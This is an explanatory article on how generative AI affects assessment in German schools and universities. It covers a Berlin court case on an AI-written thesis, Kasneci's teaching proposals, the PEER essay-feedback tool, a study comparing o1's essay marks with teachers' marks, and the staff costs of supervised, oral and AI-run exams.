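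A Berlin court has since decided a case without relying on prima facie proof, according to juspol's *KI in der Abschlussarbeit vor Gericht, zweiter Akt* (2026), an AI-assisted post by a tutoring firm for police students. The court left the burden of proof with the examining authority and asked whether the evidence as a whole convinced it that a business student had used AI for his bachelor's thesis. The student cited software that had classified the thesis as human, but he still lost. Among other things, the judges pointed to mistranslations. The thesis changed a German source's figure from *Milliarden* (thousands of millions) to *Billionen* (millions of millions), apparently by way of the English "billions". A careless human translator could make that mistake too, but anyone can check it against the source, which isn't possible with a detector's score.

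## How should schools and universities change their exams?

In the Kassel cases, some of the best evidence about who had done the work came from asking the students to explain it. A university could make such explanations part of every exam, rather than asking for them only when an examiner is suspicious. Kasneci's own proposals start instead with what students should learn and what teachers need.

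### Kasneci's proposals

In "ChatGPT for good?", Kasneci and colleagues called for curricula in which students use language models creatively and as a complement to their own work. In a history class, students might ask ChatGPT to argue that railways caused Britain's industrial growth, then check each claim against sources and write a better version themselves. This is good practice in telling supported claims from unsupported ones. As graded homework, though, it has the same weakness as the essay it replaces, because a student can ask the model to criticise and rewrite its own text.

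The exam slide from March 2023 has a similar gap. It states the thesis that ChatGPT cannot pass a good exam, and below it Krusche and Kasneci propose fostering and testing the "4 Cs" (critical thinking, creativity, collaboration and communication), but they name no exam format for any of them. A teacher can observe collaboration and communication directly, by watching a group divide its work or hearing a student answer an objection. But examiners usually judge critical thinking and creativity from text, which a model can write. A university that adopted the four skills would still have to decide which of them students must show under supervision.

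In the February 2023 interview with TUM, Kasneci also asked for "ganzheitliche Lehrkonzepte" (holistic teaching concepts), further training for teachers, and better research on how language models affect learning. She advised all teachers to try the tools out with their pupils in the meantime.

By 2026 her advice had become more guarded. According to the TUM Center for Educational Technologies, she told *didacta* that many schools still lack the stable networks, devices and teaching concepts they would need to use AI systematically. She wants them to move from public chatbots to systems designed for learning. She advises students to build basic skills first, which for essays means learning to write one before asking an AI system for feedback. She thinks teachers need continuing training, not just one-off training during their degree, because the technology changes so fast. She also thinks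 they need a say in how developers design the tools.

Her view of fairness has shifted too. In 2023 she stressed that ChatGPT could help disadvantaged learners. In 2026 she warned that pupils with strong prior knowledge and a supportive home are more likely to use AI well, while others may be tempted to have it do their work. If she is right, graded homework that allows AI could widen the gap, and schools would first need to teach pupils in class how to use it.

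Germany's education ministers have since moved closer to her position on curricula. They have added AI to their framework of digital skills, as bildungsklick's *Was Schüler:innen im Umgang mit KI können sollen* reports. Under the framework, pupils should understand AI, use it creatively and purposefully, and judge its results critically. These are learning goals, so schools still have to work out how to test whether pupils meet them.

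### How PEER comments on a draft

PEER, the essay tutor from Kasneci's group, fits her advice to write first and use AI afterwards, because it needs a draft to work on. As Seßler, Xiang and colleagues describe in *PEER*, the pupil enters the topic, type of essay, school year and type of school, then types in the text or uploads a photo of it. PEER puts all this into two prepared, differently worded instructions for a language model to analyse the text and suggest improvements as a teacher would. The pupil then picks the more useful of the two replies.

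The developers use these choices to rate the instructions, as chess federations rate players. Each choice counts as a game, in which the instruction behind the preferred reply gains rating points and the other loses them. PEER then draws highly rated instructions more often, but still uses the others sometimes. Instructions to act as a friendly teacher, with details about the type of essay, have earned the highest ratings. This method finds the feedback that users like, which may not be what most improves their writing.

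Seßler's slides about PEER include its feedback on a pupil's adventure story. PEER praises the ending and advises against repetition, suggesting, for example, that the pupil replace "The boy walked on and came to a cave guarded by a dragon" with "The boy walked on and finally came to the dragon's cave". The new sentence is shorter but leaves out that the dragon guards the cave. A pupil who copies it lets the software change a small detail of the plot.

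Users had uploaded more than 4,000 essays by the time of the PEER paper. Teachers liked the respectful tone and quick replies, but found some comments too general, such as advice to "use more adjectives". PEER also sometimes treated the paired male and female job titles common in German as redundant. The developers had not yet run a larger study with users, so these reports can't show whether pupils' writing improved.

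Pupils can revise their essays after each round of comments and resubmit them as often as necessary. PEER could therefore support process-oriented assessment, in which teachers look at drafts and revisions as well as the finished text. If a school kept every version, a teacher could see whether a pupil responded to a comment about weak evidence by finding a source or only reworded the sentence.

Seßler and colleagues don't describe such a record for teachers, and according to TUM's project page, PEER collects essays anonymously. A school that wanted to grade the process would therefore need named accounts and stricter privacy rules. It would also need some supervised writing, because saved versions of a text don't show who made the changes.

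### Can a language model mark essays?

In 2023, Kasneci and colleagues suggested semi-automated grading under human oversight, which could ease teachers' heavy workload. In *Can AI grade your essays?* (2024), Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues, including Kasneci, calculate that a German teacher with three classes of 25, four tests a year and a practice essay for each test has about 600 essays to correct.

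The researchers took 20 stories that pupils in years 7 and 8 at two German secondary schools had written for assessment. 37 teachers each rated three stories on ten criteria, from the headline to spelling, using a scale from 1 to 6, with 6 the best. Each story had between three and seven raters. Five language models then rated every story ten times on the same criteria.

OpenAI's o1, a new model at the time, agreed most closely with the teachers. The agreement figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means that o1 and the teachers put the stories in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

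| Criterion | Agreement between o1 and teachers | Teachers' average | o1's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement | 0.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |
| Spelling and punctuation | 0.81 | 3.43 | 2.91 |
| Plot logic | 0.61 | 3.93 | 5.19 |
| Main part | 0.47 | 3.77 | 4.78 |
| Introduction | 0.13 | 3.85 | 4.87 |

On the overall judgement, GPT-4 reached 0.58 and GPT-3.5 0.42. The two open models, which a school could run on its own computers, reached only 0.31 and 0.09, and their ratings of the same story varied widely between runs.

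A school could correct o1's high overall ratings by subtracting about three-quarters of a point. The weak agreement on content would be harder to correct, because o1 often ranked the stories in a different order from the teachers. The main part and the plot logic also mattered most to the teachers' overall judgement.

The figure of 0.74 comes from only 20 stories, so it is uncertain, with a rough 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.9. It measures how closely o1 agrees with the average of several teachers. A single teacher would also differ from that average, but the paper doesn't report by how much, so we can't tell whether o1 marks worse than a typical teacher. Newer models may do better, but the study tested only stories, and its results may not apply to term papers, which need arguments and sources.

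The results support a modest form of semi-automated grading, in which a model comments on spelling and expression while the teacher reads for content and sets the mark. *Can AI grade your essays?* likewise recommends o1 only as an assistive tool. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) also keeps human judgement in its plan for Estonia's national exams. That safeguard depends on teachers checking the AI's output, and some in Germany already let AI award marks unchecked, according to News4teachers' *KI im Schulalltag* (2026).

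### A term paper in a course of 200

Even perfect marking wouldn't reveal whether the student wrote the paper. Several German academics therefore propose oral or supervised exams. Kasneci doesn't explicitly call for either in the 2023 paper, the TUM interview or the slides, and her centre's summary of the *didacta* interview contains no such call.

Weßels (2023), a professor of business information systems in Kiel, predicted in January 2023 that oral exams would increase as papers that merely describe existing literature lost importance. Pretschner and Heckmann suggest more regular in-person exams as a possible solution for students who see homework mainly as a source of marks. In *KI im wiss. Kontext*, Kolegbe (2025) lists oral defences among ten possible formats and would rather assess students throughout a course than only at the end.

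Not every exam needs such a change. Karl (2026), in *KI*, proposes asking what AI can do in each exam and how much that alters what the result shows. In a term paper written at home, AI can do nearly everything, which greatly alters what the result shows. Universities have mostly made easier changes so far. Karl cites a 2025 survey in which 87 percent of German universities had revised the declaration students sign to confirm that their work is their own, but only 43 percent had revised their exam regulations. A new declaration makes the rules clearer but gives examiners no further evidence that students did the work themselves.

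Suppose 200 history students each write a term paper on railways and industrial growth, and each paper takes 30 minutes to mark. The table compares the staff time for three alternatives. Apart from the 15 minutes for each defence, the times are illustrative assumptions, and a department could replace them with its own.

| Format | Staff time | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Term paper alone | 200 × 30 minutes of marking | 100 hours |
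| Three-hour supervised essay instead | 200 × 20 minutes of marking, plus two invigilators at four sittings | 91 hours |
| Term paper with a 15-minute oral defence | 100 hours of marking, plus 50 hours for one examiner | 150 hours |
| Term paper with two assessed drafts and an AI-use log | 100 hours of marking, plus 200 × 25 minutes | 183 hours |

The supervised essay takes the least staff time of the three, though the department has to find rooms for it. It shows whether a student can build an argument in three hours, but does not test research or redrafting.

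A 2024 keynote at Universität Bamberg included an exam design that keeps some of the longer writing process. Students receive eight unsupervised essay tasks with peer feedback and must complete at least six to sit a three-hour supervised essay, which the lecturer marks by criteria announced in advance. Students can still have ChatGPT write the practice essays, but they will then take the exam without having practised.

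Students can bring AI into the exam room by hiding a phone or by memorising an answer they generated beforehand. Unfamiliar questions make the second method harder. Supervised exams can also be taken on computers and allow the use of AI. *Prüfungen in Zeiten von KI* (Rathjens, 2026) describes computer rooms at the University of Potsdam where examiners can regulate and monitor access to AI tools. A lecturer could allow a model for one task and block it for the next, which would suit Kasneci's proposal for complementary use much better than homework does.

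According to other slides from Universität Potsdam (2026), supervised exams without aids would greatly reduce the risk of cheating but could displace exams that test what students can do with their knowledge, a drawback the table leaves out. The slides also suggest adding an oral component to term papers.

An oral defence keeps the long research paper and tests whether the student understands it. An examiner might ask why the paper relies on freight figures from one decade, or what evidence would change its conclusion. A student who had ChatGPT write the paper and never studied it will struggle with such questions, but one who studied it carefully may do well. A good defence is therefore strong evidence of understanding but weaker evidence of writing ability. In a defence by video call, the student could also read a chatbot's answers from a second screen.

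Assessed drafts cost the most under these assumptions and are the easiest of the three to fake. In *AI in lecture halls*, an article in Schaeffler's company magazine, a lecturer at Landshut University of Applied Sciences describes asking students for an appendix that lists the models they used, their prompts and the purpose of each. The lecturer is still working out how to assess these appendices. A lecturer can tell from an honest appendix whether a student used AI to test an argument or to avoid making one, but a dishonest student can leave prompts out, or have a model write a clumsy first draft and two plausible revisions.

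As a partial remedy, guidance from USTP (2026), an Austrian university of applied sciences, suggests requiring students who are allowed to use AI to justify, apply or reflect on their work personally. Asking each student questions about the log for five minutes would add about 17 hours for 200 students. Without these questions, drafts and logs are better suited to formative assessment, where students gain little by faking them.

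For a course this size, the supervised essay is the best choice if the grade should certify that students can argue a case. If it should certify that they can do research, the department needs the paper and the defence, and has to find another 50 hours.

### Objections to oral exams

Those hours are the most common objection. Schulz and Halbherr (2025), in *Future Talk*, note that adding an oral exam makes assessment more laborious, and their slides include the thesis that oral exams are "keine Alternative" (no alternative) in the age of generative AI. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites more encouraging research on computing courses by Reckinger and Reckinger, who used teaching assistants to run oral exams in courses with hundreds of students. Five assistants could hold the 200 defences in ten hours each. The university would still have to pay for 50 hours and train the assistants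 to the same standard.

A department could also question a random 40 of the 200 students, which would take ten hours. Every student would have to prepare, but one who cheated would have an 80 percent chance of not being questioned. The 160 students not chosen would still be graded on the paper alone, and a German university would have to check whether its rules allow this unequal treatment.

Students in an oral exam may face questions of different difficulty if there are several examiners, or if a single examiner gets tired. The usual remedy is a script with fixed questions and marking criteria. Ohmann and Novak tested a scripted oral final at several institutions, and *Scalable Conversational Assessment* reports that students liked it and instructors trusted what it measured. Neither result shows that two examiners would give the same student the same mark. The first students to finish can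 also pass on the questions, so examiners need several versions of equal difficulty.

Anxiety is harder to address through organisation alone, because a nervous student may know far more than they manage to say. Reckinger and Reckinger found that stress fell after students' first oral exam and that students across demographic groups had positive experiences. But a single defence at the end of term gives students no chance to get used to the format. A short ungraded rehearsal would help, though it would take more staff time.

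Some universities are trying to save that time by letting AI ask the questions. Weßels predicted such "Prüfbots" (exam bots) in 2023. *The Gen Z stare meets the mysterious perfect homework assignment* (Gecker, 2026) reports that oral exams are returning in the United States. A photograph with the article shows a student at New York University's business school using an oral AI agent in class.

*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) gives costs based on two groups of students, in autumn 2025 and spring 2026. A 30-minute exam costs about $3.40 once a course has used up the minutes in its software subscription. For 1,000 students that is about $3,400, compared with roughly $25,000 for two human graders. At the same rate, 200 defences of 15 minutes would cost about $330.

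An AI examiner can give every student the same instructions and doesn't get tired, but equal treatment doesn't guarantee accurate marks. The essay study found that a model can be fairly consistent from one run to the next and still score content differently from teachers. Students who take the exam at home can get answers from another chatbot, so the university still needs a room and an invigilator. Preparation takes the most work, because someone has to write the questions and marking criteria and collect the cases to discuss, though the course can reuse this material and AI can help draft it.
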